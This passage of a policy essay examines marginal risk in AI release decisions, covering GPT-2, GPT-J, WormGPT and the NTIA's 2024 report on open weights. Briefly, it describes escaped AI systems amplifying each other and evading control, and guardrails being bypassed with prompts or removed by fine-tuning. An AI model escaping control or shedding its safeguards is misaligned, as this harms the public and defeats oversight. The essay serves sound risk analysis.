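# Judging the risk of an AI model release against the systems already accessible

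## What it means to compare a release with what is already available

In AI governance, marginal risk is the risk that a new AI model adds to a world where people already have other models, search engines, textbooks and expert help. The idea matters most when a developer is about to release a model that could do harm. Suppose a company has trained a model that can help a novice break into computer networks, and a rival's model of equal or greater ability has been free to download for three months. The company can ask how dangerous its model is or how much danger its release would add. The answers can differ greatly, and only the second depends on what other companies have done.

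The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI safety, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and this section uses the same definition. A model's absolute risk is all the risk it poses, including harm that other tools would have caused anyway. Its marginal risk is the difference it makes relative to a baseline, which is the state of the world chosen for comparison. Aggregate risk is the total from all the AI systems people can access. Everyone is exposed to the aggregate risk, but a developer can honestly report a model's absolute or marginal risk without mentioning it.

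Many leading developers have written some version of this comparison into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework by October 2025. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards (refusals, misuse filters, access limits, protection of the model against theft) or hold the model back.

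Older industries tend to set absolute limits on risk. In US aviation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, regardless of how other aircraft perform. Relative standards also predate their use by AI developers. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, the French initials for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB addresses a slightly different question from the one AI developers are asking, as the arithmetic below will show.

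### Why a difference is easier to measure than a total

There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to work out a yearly rate. Williams and colleagues argue that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is generally hard to determine because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence. They add that a comparison can still be meaningful when both of the numbers being compared are uncertain.

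Researchers can measure uplift, or how much better someone performs a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools, fairly directly. They give two groups of similar people the same task, or a harmless stand-in for it, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. They don't need to estimate how many would-be attackers exist. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that such studies on weapons and cyberattacks usually use internet search as the baseline, sometimes without stating it. *MARIA* (2025) makes a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes are often delayed, unknowable or too expensive to establish, even for the old process, so it is more practical to measure the difference between the old process and the AI system.

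*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all the routes. An uplift study gives evidence about P but not about N, and the model could have its largest effect on N, since a tool that makes attacks easy also draws in people who would never have tried.

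The size of the baseline also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For cybercrime, nobody knows the baseline precisely. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Across that interval, a 5% increase would add between $5 billion and $50 billion a year. Even a developer that knew exactly how much its model improves an attacker's chances might therefore be unable to estimate the added damage to within a factor of ten.

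For some harms, subtracting the baseline risk makes no difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and distinguishes this from dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. The second kind of danger would not exist without AI, so the marginal risk of the first system capable of it equals its absolute risk.

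### The baselines in use

Williams and colleagues list four things with which a developer might compare a new model:

- Human performance on the same task.
- The state of the world at an earlier date, for example with only the models available in 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made this comparison in 2024 when it evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
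- A competitor's model.

Tools such as internet search often serve as a baseline too, alone or combined with the others, and small differences in wording can then matter a great deal. Amazon's 2025 framework concerns uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which leaves unclear whether other models are part of the comparison. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, concerns uplift beyond currently available tools and information, and expressly includes open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each time someone publishes a better open-weight model, a new release must therefore provide more uplift to count as an added risk under Microsoft's framework.

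*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, divides these baselines into two broader kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, which for the paper's purposes can mean one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so a comparison with a competitor's current model is post-AI. The pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while the post-AI baseline rises with every dangerous release, so a series of individually small increases in risk can accumulate.

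A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over the years for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing a 2026 model with a 2023 baseline therefore measures some of those unrelated changes as well as the model's effect.

Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and the wording of their thresholds supports this. Anterola and colleagues compared the main companies' cyberattack thresholds and found that Google DeepMind specified its comparison ("without generative AI"), while neither of OpenAI's two thresholds specified one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) interprets most frameworks as comparing new models with the current state of the art rather than with people or tools that use no AI.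 These readings seem to conflict, perhaps partly because one framework can contain both baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline, in effect a pre-AI one, when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards, but it reserved the right to reconsider which safeguards it required in light of what other developers had done.

A developer that commits to a post-AI baseline still has to decide which systems the baseline includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises two unresolved questions about this. The first is whether to include the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. If its own systems count, a company can raise the baseline against which added risk is measured simply by releasing more of them. The second is whether to include systems that competitors are expected to release. If those count, the paper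 warns, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A developer releases an open-weight model by letting anyone download its weights. People can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts, change the filters or switch the model off.

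Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave an early statement of marginal risk with open models in mind. Whether a model is open affects both sides of the comparison. For the new release, how much harm a capability does depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on AI-enabled harm. It equals 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's interface, falls below 1 where the developer vets users, and can exceed 1 for open weights. Their values are illustrative assumptions, and they describe the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their model.

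An open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently, but a closed model can be withdrawn. A developer that publishes weights because a closed rival already offers the same ability is making an irreversible decision based on a fact that could change next week. Partly for this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to release decisions that rest only on comparison with other models.

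It is also unclear whether a closed model's abilities count as available. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". They grade precautions by how a release compares with the best closed models: the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed them, standardised evaluation for those at parity, and lighter measures for those well below. But an ability behind a closed model's filters is not cheap and accessible to a person planning an attack, so an open model at parity may give that person something new. Tse and colleagues address much of this problem with two other recommendations. They want developers to judge open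 weights by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through further training, and to treat an open model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

### A formula and a worked example

Let S be the set of accessible systems and R(S) the aggregate risk from all of them together. A new model m then adds

R(S with m) − R(S)

Choosing a baseline means choosing what goes into S, which contains no modern AI for a pre-AI baseline and the most dangerous systems people can already use for a post-AI baseline. The rest of the comparison depends on how R changes when systems are combined, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

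System A is already available and, on its own, would create a 2% chance of disaster each year. System B, which its developer is considering releasing, would also create a 2% chance each year on its own.

If A and B are perfect substitutes, anyone who could cause the disaster with B could also cause it with A, and would. Releasing B therefore adds no risk, and the yearly risk stays at 2%.

If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither system causes a disaster in a given year is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. The total risk is therefore 3.96%. B adds 1.96 percentage points rather than 2 because there is a 0.04% chance that both systems would cause a disaster in the same year.

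If A and B are more dangerous together, the pair creates a route to disaster that neither creates alone. Suppose this route adds an independent 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99), or 4.92%, so B adds 2.92 percentage points, which is more than the 2% risk it poses alone.

| How A and B relate | Risk with A only | Risk with A and B | What B adds | B's absolute risk |
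|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 2% |
| Independent | 2% | 3.96% | 1.96 points | 2% |
| More dangerous together | 2% | 4.92% | 2.92 points | 2% |

B adds 2 points in every row when measured against a pre-AI baseline, which leaves A out of S. A developer has to work out how the systems interact only when using a post-AI baseline, and a claim that B adds little is then as much about that interaction as about B.

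A new system can be no more dangerous than an existing one and still add risk. B is as dangerous as A in all three rows, so comparing the two models gives a difference of zero each time, but the added risk ranges from zero to almost 3 points. Comparing the models this way is enough when the new system replaces the old one, which is the situation *MARIA* addresses. It can mislead when the old system remains available, as a competitor's model does when another developer releases a new one.

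The top row also depends on the order of release. If B had come out first, A would have added nothing. Once both are available, each developer can truthfully point to the other and report a marginal risk of zero, and neither report would include the 2%.

### Which harms take which form

Deliberate misuse comes closest to substitution. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will look for the best tool, so if the existing system A is as good as the new system B, releasing B changes little. Williams and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that its conditions always hold, such as the attacker knowing about A and being able to switch to it easily. Some misuse belongs in the bottom row instead. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can get harmful results by combining models that are each safe on their own.

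Accidents are more like the middle row, but measured by the number of cases rather than by probability. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that offer bad health advice, assist a suicide attempt or worsen a user's mental illness. Users don't seek out the model most likely to harm them in these ways. Harm grows with the number of people exposed, so what B adds depends on where its users come from. For example, A might have ten million users before B's release, B might attract ten million, and each system might cause one serious incident a year per million users. If B's users are all new to such systems, yearly incidents rise from ten to twenty. If they have all switched from A, the total stays at ten, though A's poor safety record does not protect the people who use B.

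The essay *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, is most persuasive on this point. Its example is a biology laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month, and a second laboratory that is just as careless. The second does not excuse the first. The formula gives the same answer, because leaks from separate laboratories are roughly independent. The total monthly risk is 1.99%, so either laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the risk from the other. The example therefore shows that it is wrong to assume without checking that one risk replaces another, but it does not show that subtracting the existing risk is wrong. The essay also argues that developers should be coordinating to build no system with an unacceptable risk, and calculating marginal risk does not answer that objection.

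Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system, is the strongest candidate for the bottom row. Williams and colleagues reason that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double that chance. Several escaped models might also amplify one another's behaviour, or exchange code and strategies, and so be harder to contain than any one of them alone, though the size of this effect is conjecture.

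The essay concedes in a footnote that developers build with similar technology, so their risks are correlated. If one company's method of controlling its model fails, the others' methods may well fail for the same reason, so a second system adds less risk than it would if the failures were independent. A commenter on the essay offered a deliberately simple model in which the overlap is larger still. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone. The first such system settles the outcome, and it has only a 10% chance of being sufficiently aligned with human interests. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 2.88 percentage points, which could look modest in a safety report even though the total risk is almost 90%.

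The cases that follow range from a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 to the models that developers withheld in 2026. In each, the judgment of risk depends on which of these forms of comparison fits the harm and on what the decision-makers included in the baseline.

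## GPT-2, its replications and GPT-J, 2019 to 2021

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and declined to release the full version. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and had learned by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released only a version about 8% of the full size and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

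When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The case for withholding GPT-2 therefore depended from the start on whether others could reproduce it and how soon they would.

### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 with time in between to study their effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's original stance.

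| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Small enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Much less open to misuse than the full model, and many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model of the full size |
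| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, with no strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how people were using the models already released, and the demand for good uses. It also considered how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and when, and said that this "evolving replication landscape" had informed its decision. This was an early example of the post-AI baseline described in the previous section, but it included systems other people could build as well as systems the public could use.

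In August 2019, OpenAI noted that the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. The public still could not download one with 1.5 billion, partly because some groups that could have released one chose not to. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds language models, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had both adopted a staged approach to release similar to OpenAI's.

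Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full version. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish. But that increase, 0.19 points, was measured against a version OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. Measured against the 355-million version, released in May, it was 0.84 points. The result therefore depended heavily on whether a developer may count its own earlier releases in the baseline.

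There was little evidence either that GPT-2 was being misused or that it was not. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. It conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated actors could replicate an unreleased model.

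### Two copies by students

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate the full GPT-2 model in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google's research cloud programme lent him the specialised chips, the expensive part, for free. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

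OpenAI then helped Leahy test his copy of GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, OpenAI's model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 8.6, compared with 109.5 for Leahy's. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, and he attributed the gap to differences in the training setup. He still kept the model private because he had come to think that researchers should learn to respect one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

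Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had more success. In August 2019, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version, they published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. *OpenGPT-2*, written with Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google had again provided. The students adapted the code of Grover, the Washington and Allen Institute team's model, and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Their copy performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

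They gave two reasons for publishing. First, OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, so many others could too. Second, defenders needed models of this kind because they were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

The first reason does not quite establish that publication added little risk. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by then, but nobody had put a full-size copy online. A spammer who wanted one at the start of August needed perhaps $50,000 and an engineer who could avoid Leahy's mistakes, but by the end of the month needed only an internet connection. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records the Brown project as a demonstration that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have copied GPT-2. That is true, but publication also made the model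 available to people who lacked the skill or computing power to copy it.

The evidence for a better defence of the students' release was not published until November. If readers found the full model's text barely more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, the release probably added little risk, mainly because of what OpenAI had already published rather than what others could have built.

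### EleutherAI's argument

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It later let customers use the model through an API, a connection to OpenAI's own computers, but did not release the weights. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants guessed developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. According to EleutherAI's own history, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao had already founded the group in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open.

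In June 2021 the group released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki had trained in about five weeks on Google's chips. Anyone could download it under a permissive licence. Komatsuzaki reported that it performed nearly as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and better than any other publicly available model of its type. GPT-J therefore added a new capability compared with the models people could already download, but not compared with OpenAI's paid service, whose largest model was almost thirty times its size.

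EleutherAI defended its larger plan, an open model on the scale of GPT-3, in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021). Much of the essay's reasoning matches the formal marginal-risk test for open models that researchers proposed three years later. EleutherAI argued that well-funded organisations already had such models or could get them, and listed six known examples from companies and institutes in the US, China and South Korea. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. Withholding an open model would therefore prevent little harm, but it would shut out researchers with little money, especially those who needed to examine a model's internal workings.

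EleutherAI held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". Leahy similarly told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released anything. His position had shifted considerably since 2019, when he withheld a model he considered nearly harmless in order to support a norm.

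EleutherAI acknowledged a limit to this argument. GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that scale could not end the world. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

### Who already had access

The most useful check on these premises is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which presents case studies of nine models with information up to November 2022. It supports the claim about well-funded actors. Google's sister company DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, only seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

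EleutherAI also claimed that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can", but this was wrong at the scale of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, the only known developers of comparable models were machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or states. EleutherAI's own attempt had reached 20 billion parameters. Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after GPT-3, was the first deliberate replication to succeed. Rethink Priorities estimated that its computing cost about $6 million in total, compared with $49 million for GPT-3.

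Volunteers could build a model the size of GPT-J, but they used computers lent by Google, which had also lent computers to Leahy and the Brown students. In *Import AI 253* (Clark, 2021), Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, found Google's support mysterious and asked whether the company actually wanted language models to proliferate on the open internet. He praised EleutherAI for at least setting out its reasons, though he did not agree with all of them. The three projects are good evidence of what skilled people could do with a sponsor. They are weaker evidence of what a criminal group could do if it had to pay for the computing itself, though a rich group could have afforded the $50,000 needed to copy GPT-2.

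### On what terms

GPT-3 was a closed model, and EleutherAI's argument that releasing weights helps researchers depends on weights being much more useful than access through OpenAI's monitored service. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, complained that GPT-3 cost money to use and that its training data was private, which made it hard to study. But if having the weights frees researchers from OpenAI's restrictions, it also frees spammers, so it would be inconsistent to count the advantage over monitored access as large for researchers and zero for spammers.

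EleutherAI could answer that a researcher may have to see inside the model, while a spammer needs only text, which OpenAI's API already sold. Figures from Rethink Priorities support this. Generating 150 million words through the API cost about $4,000 and took almost no skill. Running BLOOM, an open model similar to GPT-3, for a day would have produced as much for about $240 in computing, but only after three months of work by a very good computer science graduate. For a small-time scammer, the monitored API may have been easier to use until OpenAI noticed. Open weights mattered more to people who expected to be cut off, or who needed enough text to justify hiring someone.

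### Whether the paper was the main leak

On this premise, EleutherAI was right about its main rivals. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, and the main thing they lacked was the insight that such a model would be so useful. Rethink Priorities estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to make the discovery, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months.

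For everyone else the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise, and a paper supplies neither. In one small example, Leahy knew that GPT-2 was possible and had the published description and enough hardware, but his copy was still far worse. So the 99% figure is plausible only if nearly all the harm comes from organisations that can train their own models. If much of it comes from scammers, releasing the weights adds more risk than publishing the paper.

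GPT-3 also shows how long a capability can exist before people can access it. DeepMind had Gopher seven months after GPT-3, but delayed publishing its results by about nine months, apparently in part to delay wide access. Meta replicated GPT-3 after 23 months and gave the weights to researchers who applied. Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that, even after 30 months, no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately. A developer that included Gopher in its baseline in early 2021 would have compared its release with a system no outsider could use.

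### WormGPT, and what the participants said later

In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool it had found through a cybercrime forum. SlashNext found that the tool was based on GPT-J, according to Security Affairs. The seller advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff" and charged between €500 and €5,000 for a licence, according to Krebs on Security (2023). SlashNext's Daniel Kelley had WormGPT write an email meant to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the results unsettling.

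The WormGPT case is evidence of a criminal product and a successful demonstration, but not of victims or losses. It is a reason not to treat API access and open weights as equivalent, since WormGPT's selling point was that it lacked ChatGPT's restrictions. It is weaker evidence about the marginal risk of GPT-J, because by 2023 the seller could have started from BLOOM or another open model, and might have done so if EleutherAI had released nothing. GPT-J would have made the most difference in the year or so before those models appeared, and WormGPT came later.

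EleutherAI kept its argument but became more careful about how far it extended. Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the case for releasing their 20-billion-parameter model "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They looked most closely at the risk of speeding up AI research, which they thought was small because the leading organisations already had stronger models. On misuse, they thought the companies and governments that could afford to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's lead authors, later told the US Senate that withholding models like GPT-3 had stifled research into their limitations and biases. She gave this as the reason the group had trained its own.

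People who had worked on GPT-2 drew different lessons. Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report on the staged release, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some experts still recommended staged release, but that it depends on keeping the later stages secure. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked after 12 days. By 2024, Clark had become warier of the reasoning behind such decisions. In remarks that Willison (2024) quotes, he warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy, though he stood by the original recommendation that governments track AI's development more systematically.

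## The 2024 test for open models and its use by the US government

OpenAI and EleutherAI had each devised their own reasoning for their releases, but by late 2023 governments wanted a way to judge any developer's release. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. Two months later, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called marginal risk the critical question and described the evidence on it as "quite limited".

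In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, proposed a test for the marginal risk of deliberate misuse. It compares open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. They based it on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and staff of Meta and Hugging Face.

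### The six steps

1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who would do it and what resources they have.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. **Account for existing defences.** These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.
4. **Show evidence of marginal risk.** Given the existing risk and defences, show what open models add.
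5. **Judge how easily new defences can be built.** People will respond to a new danger, sometimes using open models to do so.
6. **State uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, an analysis may depend on a forecast of how fast models will improve.

The estimates of existing risk and existing defences set the baseline, and the evidence of marginal risk shows how much risk a release adds to it. New defences matter because the added risk on release day may shrink as people adapt.

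### Two threats with different answers

Kapoor and colleagues took two threats through all six steps, and one is making sexual images of real people without their consent. Typically, individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram target public figures or people they know. The harm is older than open models. People have long used Photoshop for it, and users of one Telegram bot, built on simpler machine-learning techniques, generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences against making the images are weak because the software runs on ordinary devices and has spread widely. Platforms can do more to stop people sharing them, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images.

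Open models let users fine-tune an image generator, which means training it further, until it can produce sexual images of a particular person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned version, people with no skill can use it. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, but users of an open model can easily get around its guardrails. Several incidents had already harmed people, and new defences looked difficult. Preventing the spread of image generators is not feasible because many run on a phone or laptop, but it would be feasible to crack down on versions tailored for this purpose. The main uncertainty was how much moderation could help when people can move to small or encrypted platforms. Even perfect safeguards on future models would not affect the models already released. The researchers concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk from this kind of misuse.

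They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for security flaws in software, judging the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and many companies pay outsiders who report them. The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way. Closed models did not look much safer. When the researchers showed flawed code to ChatGPT and to Meta's open Llama 2, both found the flaw. The developer of a closed model would struggle to refuse only the attackers, since an attacker and the code's owner ask the same question. Defenders could also add language models to their own tools, as Google had done in its malware-detection service. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep their better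 access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

An important difference between the two cases is who else benefits from the capability. A company can use a flaw-finding model to protect itself, but an image generator does little to protect the person in a fake picture. Irreversibility alone does not explain why the answers differ, because nobody can recall the weights in either case.

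### Comparing an open release with a closed one

The test allows more than one baseline. An analyst can compare an open model with the world as it is, which helps a developer decide whether to release the model at all. The analyst can also compare it with a hypothetical world in which the developer releases the same model only through an API, which helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights.

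Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed release would be safe. Its safeguards need the same scrutiny, because users can sometimes bypass a closed model's restrictions with prompts or remove them through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The comparison can be especially hard for phishing. A fraudulent email may look like any other business email, because the harm lies in a link or attachment that the model never processes, and a model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to marketers. One advantage of a closed service is that its operator can look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests. How much risk the open release adds depends on how well that monitoring works, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

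### What earlier studies had left out

The researchers also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Four of the six contained no evidence of marginal risk, and the other two, on voice-cloning scams and intimate images, contained only some.

Hazell's 2023 study of phishing showed that language models could help low-skilled criminals write personalised emails, but not that the emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Musser's 2023 study of propaganda showed that models made content cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distributing it. Kapoor and colleagues thought that maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators probably cost more than the writing. A biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues did not compare what a model provided with what people could find online. Two studies in 2024 made that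 comparison and found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack.

The one complete analysis, by Thiel and colleagues, concerned child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They also showed that most of the computer-generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion models, and considered how well the law, watermarks and other defences could counter it.

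### The NTIA's stricter definition

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, wrote the report that Biden's order required. It received 332 public comments and found that commenters generally agreed with using marginal risk. The report's background chapter, *AI Model Weights*, quotes supporters including Meta and Microsoft, which had released open models, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

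The full report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared on 30 July 2024. It concerns models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open weights make the risk greater than it would be with closed weights.
- The risk is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
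- The risk comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose a baseline, but the NTIA required a risk to exceed all the baselines at once, which made its own a demanding post-AI baseline. The agency had a practical reason to include earlier open models, since a new restriction on weights cannot remove the copies people already have.

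The definition excludes risks that smaller models also pose. Read strictly, it therefore leaves out much of the harm for which the evidence against open models was clearest. NTIA noted, for example, that people make AI-generated intimate images with models well below 10 billion parameters. The exclusion is sensible when the only question is whether to restrict large models, because such a restriction would not stop people using small ones. But risk defined this way does not measure how much harm open models do. NTIA did not apply the definition quite so strictly, and still listed these images among the harms to weigh.

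The comparison was meant to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA added that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise merely because "other equally unsafe systems already exist".

### Monitoring instead of restrictions

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave an attacker more help than information on the internet. It thought future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or improved their multi-step reasoning. Even then, an attacker would need materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. The agency called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. It suspected that the largest near-term increase would be in phishing and similar deception, and that many hackers would keep using tools that already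 worked.

It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended against restricting weights for now, partly because a ban would prevent some of the research needed to settle the question. A US ban would also do little about models released in other countries.

The NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. Tests of the best closed models were central to the plan because they could give early warning of abilities that open models tend to reach months or years later. The NTIA called this diffusion lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to track its length. Restrictions work best during that interval, before anyone publishes weights with the new ability.

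An appendix illustrates how officials might decide when to act on the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. They would ask how much training the person would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. If the weapon required a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make it with materials from a legally unrestricted supplier, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

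Although the report is based on marginal risk, this example comes closer to measuring aggregate risk. Officials would look at how easy the weapon had become to make, rather than how much the latest model had contributed, so they could act even if no single release had made much difference. But the NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

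### What became of the advice

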